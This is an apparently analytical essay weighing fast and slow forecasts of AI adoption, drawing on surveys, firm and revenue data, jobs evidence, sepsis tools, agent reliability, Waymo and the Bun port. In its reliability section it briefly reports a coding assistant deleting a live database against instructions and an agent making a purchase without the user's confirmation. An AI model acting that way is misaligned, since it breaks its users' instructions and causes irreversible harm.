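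Narayanan and Kapoor object to a widely shared chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than other famous apps. They consider the comparison misleading because Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. The chart also leaves out Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, though Threads later proved something of a disappointment. Their main objection is that two months is too short for people to change how they work, so the chart can't show whether the usual obstacles to adoption have weakened.

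They also argued that growth slows once an app runs out of curious early users, citing the fact that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users in the following year. Later growth contradicts this, as ChatGPT's weekly users quadrupled in the 14 months after August 2024. In October 2026, The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compared it with Facebook, which took eight and a half years. Four years is long enough to rule out a passing craze. But the number of weekly users doesn't distinguish someone who asks ChatGPT one question about a recipe from someone who works with it all day.

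Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, that deployment is not diffusion, is therefore still sound. They would measure diffusion by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Deployment can happen well before use. OpenAI, for example, switched on its new personal agents, called dots, by default for organizations that use ChatGPT Enterprise. A firm with 10,000 employees on that plan could have agents available to all of them the next morning, even if nobody there had a task for one yet.

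Surveys of individuals are better at distinguishing regular use of AI from a single try. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, half said they had used AI at work at some point in the year, but only 28% said they used it daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, 2026).

### The share of work done with it

Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people how much of their working time involved AI. Their August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Multiplying that share by the 25% productivity gain gives the rise in output per hour across the economy. A later version of their paper put the share of hours in late 2024 at 1% to 5%.

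They have repeated the survey every quarter since. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that workers used generative AI in 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026. The same calculation now gives:

| Period | Share of work hours | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low estimate | 0.5% | 0.125% |
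| August 2024, high estimate | 3.5% | 0.875% |
| April to June 2026 | 6.3% | 1.6% |

The 25% could also mean that a task takes a quarter less time with AI. In that case, 6.3 hours of work with AI would have taken 8.4 hours without it, a saving of 2.1 hours for every 100 worked. This is very close to the 2.2% saving that workers report. The agreement is some reason to trust the figure, although people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. Their employers also didn't necessarily get 2% more done, since an employee who finishes a report early may take a longer break.

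The range for August 2024 is a poor baseline for growth, because the quarterly series was already at 4.1% of work hours in late 2024, near its start. Since then, the share of hours spent using AI has grown by about half, and the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week has risen from 28.2% to 39.2%. Applying the logistic formula to the share of hours, with a ceiling of 90%, gives a growth rate of 0.26 to 0.3 a year. At that rate, the share would take 15 to 17 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling, and would reach 45% of work hours by about the middle of the 2030s. This is much slower than the spread of AI in *AI 2027*, but faster than the spread of electricity.

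This projection deserves little weight because curves fitted only to the early part of a rise are unreliable, and because the survey's detailed figures are noisy. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026) shows the figure for scientists and social scientists rising from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then falling to 10.1% the next quarter. That drop of about a fifth is probably noise, not a real decline in use.

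Agents create a more serious problem for measuring AI use in hours. A programmer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then works through the night, and she could reasonably report ten minutes of use. Hours of use were a good measure when people typed to a chatbot, but they could miss much of the work that the faster forecast expects AI to take over. The time people say they save may be a better measure, because she could count the week the job would otherwise have taken her.

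This second measure has not surged so far either. It rose from 1.8% of work hours in the second quarter of 2025 to just under 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

AI use is also spread thinly. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with help from AI by at least half of the people who do them.

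### Firms that use it

The most consistent record of firms' AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In early October 2026, 24.6% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. By November 1 the figure was 25.0%.

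The Bureau has changed its question twice, and the first change makes comparisons with earlier figures useless. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts. Willison (2026) found, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025 and around 30% by February 2026. Most of that jump must come from the new wording. The later rise in this group, to 40.7% by early October, is real growth because the question stayed the same.

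The second change, made to comply with an executive order, seems to have affected answers less. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then recovered.

Adoption is speeding up a little under the new wording. The share of firms using AI rose by 2.2 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, and by 5.1 points in the following five months. Adoption was also growing quickly under the old wording, rising 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen's (2026) note for the Federal Reserve, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Firms roughly expected the recent growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that during the winter and spring, 20% to 23% of firms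 expected to be using AI within six months, slightly below the share that did.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen compares three from late 2025, which put adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. The 18% is the Census Bureau's share of firms, and the 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs. The 78% comes from senior leaders and, as TechInformed explains, is the share of the labour force whose employers have adopted AI. If one firm in five uses AI and those firms employ half of all workers, adoption is 20% measured by firms and 50% measured by the workers they employ.

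*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to show how much the measured spread of AI depends on whether one counts firms or employees. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but these firms had 32% of the employees. Even among these firms, 57% used it in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI for their own tasks, about 65% used it for no more than three kinds of task.

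Firms seem to use AI more heavily after they adopt it. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied the account records of organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. They measured use in output tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output from organizations that had already joined by June 2025 grew nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth.

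This is the best evidence that AI use in firms is deepening quickly, and it comes from usage records rather than people's memories. But the researchers work for OpenAI or were paid by it, and their data cover only its customers, who tend to be larger and to spend more on research than other firms. Tokens are also a weak measure of work, because a newer model may write three pages where an older one wrote one. In the nine months when tokens grew sevenfold, the time that American workers said AI saved them grew by about a fifth. Both figures can be right, since they cover different groups, but extrapolating from tokens would lead a forecaster to expect far more change than extrapolating from time saved.

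### Firms that run agents

The two forecasts should differ most on agents, which large firms are adopting fast. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. However, McKinsey sells advice on AI, and a bank can be scaling up agents in its call centre while its other departments work as before.

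Smaller firms are further behind. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. Of these owners, 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Among those using AI, 18% had agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on AI than most. The Census Bureau's figure for firms with fewer than five employees is 23%.

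Firms that build AI into their own software are more willing than chat users to let it finish a task alone. Appel and colleagues examined how businesses use Anthropic's models through its programming interface, which lets a company's software call on a model directly. In August 2025, before most firms had tried agents, businesses handed over the task in 77% of these uses rather than working through it with the model, compared with about half of conversations on Anthropic's chat website. Customers who connect AI to their systems therefore mostly want it to do the work, but we can't tell from this how many firms will make the effort to connect it.

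### What people pay for it

Revenue is better evidence than user counts that people value AI, because people may try a free app out of curiosity but seldom keep paying for something they don't value. Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat, which attributes the second figure to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar.

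Anthropic, which went public in November, disclosed about 40 million customers. It earned about $425 per customer in the quarter, compared with about $100 per paying user at OpenAI. The companies may define customers differently, and both also earn money from businesses that build on their models. Even so, Anthropic is earning much more than OpenAI, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, presumably because Anthropic's customers use AI more intensively.

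OpenAI's figure of $10 billion a quarter is uncertain. It comes to $40 billion a year, which matches press reports from August, but in late September Axios reported from unnamed sources that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Annual recurring revenue is usually the latest month's revenue times twelve, so it can be well above annualized quarterly sales when a company is growing fast. A $30 billion gap is still hard to explain this way, and at least one of the figures probably counts something different. Anthropic's figure of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, is more consistent with press reports. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

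Together the two companies earn about $108 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world output. That is extraordinary growth for products that hardly existed four years ago. Still, revenue would be far larger if AI were doing a large share of office work, even at a tenth of the wages it replaced. Customers may get far more value from AI than they pay for it, but some are start-ups spending investors' money, and others are large firms paying for licences that few employees use. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that people value AI and still doubt that firms have reorganized around it, because a firm can spend heavily on AI to help with its existing procedures.

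### Profit and output

If AI were already changing how firms operate, some of them should be earning more. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents reported that AI had at least some effect on their firm's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of large firms scaling up agents rose by about half.

This supports the slower forecast, though less strongly than it first appears. A firm that went from a 0.1% gain to a 5% gain would count as a yes in both years. Competition can also hide real savings. If every insurer cuts the cost of handling a claim, they may all lower their premiums, and the savings will go to customers rather than shareholders. And, as the J-curve implies, firms still paying to redesign their work would not expect a profit yet.

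Executives report small effects on output too. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms had adopted AI, nine in ten executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives who regularly used AI themselves did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives surveyed expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4%. That is less than half a percentage point a year, roughly in line with what the work-hours calculation suggests.

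American executives were more positive in another survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them and found gains in labour productivity that varied between sectors, though the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Their *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow, and adds that the benefits seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. The work-hours calculation leaves out these benefits, because a firm that develops better products with AI may gain a lot without saving any working time.

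National output is harder to interpret because AI companies and their suppliers are building so many data centres. The construction counts towards output even if the finished buildings stand idle. In July, a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed public indicators for separating growth due to this kind of investment from growth due to other firms using AI to produce more.

### Jobs

Evidence of job losses is concentrated among the young. In *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update to their research, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was putting many people out of work overall.

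Liu and Webber combined online job advertisements with the Census Bureau's survey in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note. They found no sign that industries or firms with more AI had cut back on advertising jobs. The two results can both be true, because a software firm could advertise as many jobs as before but ask for five years of experience, which would exclude new graduates. The 19% gap could also have other causes, such as technology firms pulling back after heavy hiring during the pandemic.

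Estimates of how AI affects jobs depend heavily on what researchers ask. Only 2% of the AI-using firms that Bonney and colleagues studied had reduced employment because of AI, while 66% used it to help people with their tasks. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 6% of small businesses that used AI had cut staff and 5% had added them. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports on a survey that also asked about hires that never happened, in which 26% of small businesses had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off in response to AI. For every firm that laid someone off, about four had decided against hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's result suggests that such a drop in hiring would hurt people looking for their first job most.

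Deeper use of AI may also affect jobs differently from casual use. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to have shrinking employment if they used AI in more business functions and had invested in it for their operations. After controlling for those two factors, they found no such link for firms where workers used AI for their own tasks. A struggling firm might both cut staff and turn to AI, so the link does not prove that AI caused the losses. But if it did, today's small effects on employment would be a poor guide to what happens when the typical firm uses AI in more than three functions.

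Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. Both forecasts are far from Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, but the people making them had mostly used AI as a chatbot for an hour or two a week.

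## Whether safety requirements hold back AI in high-stakes work

Most people in these surveys use AI for work in which a mistake does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, say that AI use in consequential tasks lags decades behind invention and that safety is a major reason. They expect regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to maintain this lag.

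### Software that makes decisions about people

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a review of software that bases decisions about people on predictions of what they will do or what will happen to them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 such uses, from setting bail to pricing life insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor say most of these rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression with a few hand-picked inputs. They rarely found newer methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and never found transformers, the design behind large language models. They argue that a more complex model is harder to test for every situation in which it will be used.

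The review also suggests another explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. If so, a complex model would hardly beat an old regression at predicting who will miss a court date, and a court would have little reason to switch even if it ignored safety.

Institutions also adopted many of these tools without good evidence that they worked. In 2013 the Netherlands introduced an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, and the scandal led the cabinet to resign. Cases like this strongly support having safety requirements, but they are poor evidence that existing ones hold institutions back.

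### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example, the sepsis tool, has the same weakness. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic, which released the tool around 2017. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

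Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the tool independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured how well its scores predicted sepsis in 27,697 adults hospitalized at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was only 0.63, and the tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 of the 38,455 hospital stays, and 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

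Part of the discrepancy came from how Epic defined the start of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers used the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The tool also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a high score to a patient whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

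| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors had also ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so before doctors acted, staff could have done as well by picking patients at random. Any prediction is harder at that stage because doctors have ordered fewer tests, but an early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor has noticed the sepsis.

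Epic objected that the 2021 study had not calibrated the tool to the hospital's own patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Later results partly support Epic. In 2022 it released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The AUCs fell only slightly when the study excluded scores from after doctors acted.

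False alarms are still a problem. When the second version was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also tested the second version, but judged each score separately instead of each hospital stay. It found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the first. The second version relies on gradient-boosted trees, a method that statisticians developed around 2000. The method took about two decades to become this product, which then reached 731 hospitals in only three years. That fits the claim that use lags decades behind invention, but hospitals' caution can't explain most of the delay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version before any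 independent test, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients.

Alexander exaggerates in the other direction when he says there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested one called TREWS at five hospitals over two years. Doctors evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of them, according to the Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* says the tool drew on eight years of research. If careful development takes that long, safety does slow AI down, but mainly for developers who choose to be careful.

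### How errors add up

An agent that works alone needs to be far more reliable than a tool that raises alerts, because its errors accumulate. If the steps of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has a 90% chance.

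Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its errors completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it does as well as an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right without repairs. Repairing errors helps most in programming, where an agent can run a test, see it fail and try again. An agent that sends a refund to the wrong customer may not notice the mistake, and may be unable to get the money back if it does.

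The same reasoning applies to METR's measure, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If that length is eight hours and the agent is equally likely to fail in any minute of work, it would complete 2.6-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it could reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. In METR's 2025 measurements, the 80% length was roughly a fifth of the 50% length, rather than the third that a constant failure rate would give. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for agents than others of the same length. A firm could accept this if it knew which tasks were harder.

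This gap does not by itself imply decades of delay. Growing from seven minutes to eight hours takes about six doublings. If the length of task that AI can complete with 99% reliability doubled every four months, as METR's measure at 50% reliability has since 2024, that would take about two years. Reaching eight hours at 99.9% reliability would take just over three years at the same rate. The slower forecast therefore depends on reliability improving more slowly than ability.

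Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that it has. Narayanan, a co-author, based his statement that reliability rose by only five or ten points on this research. The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

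To measure consistency, they gave each task a score of

(2p − 1)²

where *p* is now the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts score only 0.36.

Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. If neither the firm nor the agent can identify the hard tasks hidden among METR's easy ones, the firm can't send those tasks to a person.

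Rabanser and colleagues chose to measure reliability separately from accuracy, which makes progress look smaller than it would to an employer. If an agent always failed the same 30% of tasks and its successor always failed the same 5%, the successor would score no higher on consistency, even though it failed a sixth as often. The team also tested only one agent setup per benchmark. The results show that reliability doesn't rise automatically with ability, but they don't show how fast it would rise if developers concentrated on it. Calibration and compliance with rules did improve noticeably, and the team suspects that developers trained for them.

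Companies sometimes deploy unreliable AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that an OpenAI agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is the best long-running test of whether safety requirements hold back AI, because errors can kill and developers have worked on automating it for decades. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were testing computer-steered vans in the 1980s. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, 11 years after Google started and more than 30 years after the first prototypes.

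Growth was much faster after that. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months. Waymo had added seven of its ten cities in the previous year. By September it operated in 15 cities across eight states, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026).

It is unclear how much rides have grown since March, because reports late in the year still put them at half a million a week. Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that September was a record month in California, with 1,528,823 driverless rides, but that it followed a sluggish summer. Waymo drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger.

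Waymo's fleet is also concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver. The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, and Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Uber provides more than a million rides an hour worldwide, so it provides as many rides in half an hour as Waymo does in a week.

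Waymo's safety record is now strong. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's own figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in these figures, and federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses. But the human baseline for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to reverse that result.

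The number of miles needed to prove safety helps explain both the slow start and the fast growth. American drivers kill someone about once every 80 million miles. By the arithmetic used earlier for invoices, a company would need about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably confident that its cars did better. Waymo's cars each drive about 50,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 100 would need 48 years to drive that far, while a fleet of 4,000 needs about 14 months. Regulators let Waymo start with few cars in few places before it had that much evidence. Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they showed the cars' safety much sooner.

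Both sides can cite the history of self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that safety made developers spend decades on a single occupation, and that even now the service covers only parts of some cities. Alexander can say that safety stopped being an obstacle once the cars were good enough, and then became a reason to adopt them. Slow growth followed by fast growth doesn't show which side is right, because both expect it.

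It matters more whether each new job would have to repeat the slow start. In driving, Waymo needed many years to prepare for its first few cities and then added most of the others in about 18 months, much as later countries electrified faster by copying American factories. It still sends cars with human drivers to map a new city before it offers rides. But there is no evidence yet from driverless cars that progress in driving shortens the wait in other jobs, such as nursing. General-purpose agents might carry more over from one job to the next, because they use the same model for every job.

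Once they are dependable, office agents could also spread much faster than driverless taxis. Waymo has to buy each car, build charging depots and hire people to help remotely when a car gets stuck. A company with a dependable software agent could offer it to every customer at once. Driverless taxis are therefore a better guide to how long it takes to make an agent dependable than to how quickly it would spread afterwards.

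### Doctors and chatbots

Medicine has both a slow route for AI and a fast one. On the slow route, a company asks the FDA to authorize a device. In 2022 the agency authorized 91 devices that use AI, including an algorithm that helps doctors spot collapsed lungs on scans, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). Authorization only allows a company to sell a device, so the count doesn't measure how many hospitals have bought or use one.

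On the fast route, a doctor opens ChatGPT, sometimes without the hospital's knowledge. As evidence, Alexander cites the study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. The American Medical Association puts the share of doctors who use AI for second opinions at 12%. As described, the two figures measure different things, so both could be true of the same group of doctors. A doctor who once asked ChatGPT whether two drugs interact has used it for a clinical decision, but may never have asked for its opinion on a diagnosis.

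Neither figure measures how many decisions AI influences. If 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for one decision in 50, it would influence about 1.5% of decisions. The 76% is good evidence that safety rules don't stop doctors from trying AI, but the 12% is a better guide to whether they rely on it for the judgement that Alexander describes. His habit of asking a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan is closer to what the 12% measures.

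He makes the same argument about lawyers, citing a 2024 study in which their use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Some came to public attention only because they cited court cases that their chatbots had invented. Lawyers therefore adopted AI before it was reliable, even in work where an error can send a client to prison.

In all these cases, a professional asks for advice and remains responsible for the decision. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants have spread widely despite their imperfect reliability. Unlike the sepsis tool, a chatbot answers only when a doctor asks, so nobody has to work through 24 false alarms to reach a true one.

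The faster forecast depends on AI doing more than advising. If a decision takes a doctor 15 minutes and checking an AI's version takes five, the doctor can make at most three times as many decisions, however good the AI becomes. Only removing the check would lift that limit, and a hospital would hesitate to remove it while courts could hold the hospital liable for the AI's mistakes. The check could also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. A doctor who has approved several hundred good suggestions in a row may start to skim new ones, and the AI would then in effect be making decisions without any regulator's authorization.

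## Whether AI can do the work of its own adoption

Before a hospital lets an AI system act without a doctor's check, somebody has to connect it to the patient records, test it and rewrite the hospital's procedures. The managers, the insurers and perhaps a regulator also have to approve. Better agents could do more and more of the connecting, testing and rewriting, but they cannot give that approval, because it counts only if it comes from the people who answer for the hospital.

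The dispute between the two forecasts depends most on what causes the delay in adopting AI. If most of the delay comes from work that AI can do, each improvement in AI will also shorten the delay, but improvements will help much less if most of it comes from waiting for people to agree.

Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, calls AI "near-trivial to integrate" into many workflows, while Narayanan and Kapoor stress changes that many parties have to make together. Both can be right, since Alexander is mostly describing the work of integrating AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly describing the need to get people to agree to changes.

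### Ten jobs

A job is labour if the result would be just as good whoever did it. It is consent if it counts only when a particular person or body does it. Suppose an insurer wants AI agents to settle routine claims. It has at least ten jobs to do:

| Job | What an agent could do | What someone must agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Finding uses | Search past claims for work that follows a pattern | Very little |
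| Connecting systems | Write and test the software that links it to the claims database | Giving the agent access |
| Cleaning data | Merge duplicates and flag contradictions | Whose record counts when two departments disagree |
| Writing down what staff know | Interview them and compare their decisions with the manual | Staff have to be willing to explain |
| Redesigning workflows | Draft new procedures and simulate them | Managers have to accept changes to their departments |
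| Training people | Tutor each employee | Employees have to give it their time |
| Checking results | Test itself on old claims and sample new ones | How many errors the firm will tolerate |
| Assigning liability | Draft the contracts | Some firm has to accept the losses |
| Obtaining approval | Prepare the application and answer questions | The board or regulator has to say yes |
| Settling who loses | Estimate the effects and propose compensation | The losers have to accept, or someone has to overrule them |

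The first seven jobs mostly require labour and the last three mostly require consent, but nearly all of them require some of both. Connecting systems, for example, is technical work, but someone also has to decide which records the agent may open. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites evidence that most companies' connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, a login system that firms use to control what each employee can see. Such a connection may work well, but a careful security department would not approve it.

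Giving consent also takes some labour, such as the reading a committee does before it meets. An agent could reduce that reading by writing a clearer application and summarizing it, but only the committee can decide to meet sooner.

### How much faster labour would help

Take an invented example in which adoption takes ten years, with six years of labour and four of consent. If the labour takes *L* years, the consent takes *C* years, and AI does the labour *k* times faster, the adoption lag becomes

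L / k + C

With *k* at 10, that is 0.6 + 4, or 4.6 years. The result depends much more on how the ten years divide than on how fast the AI works:

| Years of labour | Years of consent | Lag if labour is 10 times faster | Lag if labour is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 | 4 | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 3 | 7 | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |

If the first row is right, AI should spread at close to the pace of *AI 2027*, and if the last row is right, it should spread not much faster than it would without AI's help. Neither Alexander nor Narayanan and Kapoor give figures for the split.

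The formula assumes that a firm finishes the labour before it seeks consent. If the insurer could do both at once, its original lag would be six years, and faster labour would cut that to four. The formula also treats the time needed for consent as fixed, although faster labour could lengthen or shorten it. A committee that can consider ten proposals a month will fall behind if agents prepare a hundred. But people may agree more readily to a change that takes two weeks than to one that takes a year.

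### The Bun port

The most striking evidence that AI can do such labour comes from a software migration. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, and it is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Memory-management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs, but switching to it meant translating 535,496 lines of code.

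*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May while Sumner supervised. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of new code. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong and find out why.

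The first full run went wrong after about two minutes because the copies were undoing one another's work, so Sumner had their instructions changed. Later, the copies tried to compile the translated code and got about 16,000 errors, which they fixed. On May 14 the program passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If so, Claude cut the elapsed time by a factor of about 33 and the engineers' time by a factor of about 100. But this comparison rests on his own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which shows that the company ships the port to its users. This confirms that the port works well enough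 to use, but not how long people would have taken to write it.

The port also introduced 19 known faults that both the reviewing copies and the tests missed, and the team has since fixed them. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for an AI rewrite. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what such a project needs: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. An agent could therefore find out within minutes whether it had broken something.

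Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete multiweek software projects autonomously. The port was far larger than such a project, but it wasn't autonomous, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the agents' instructions.

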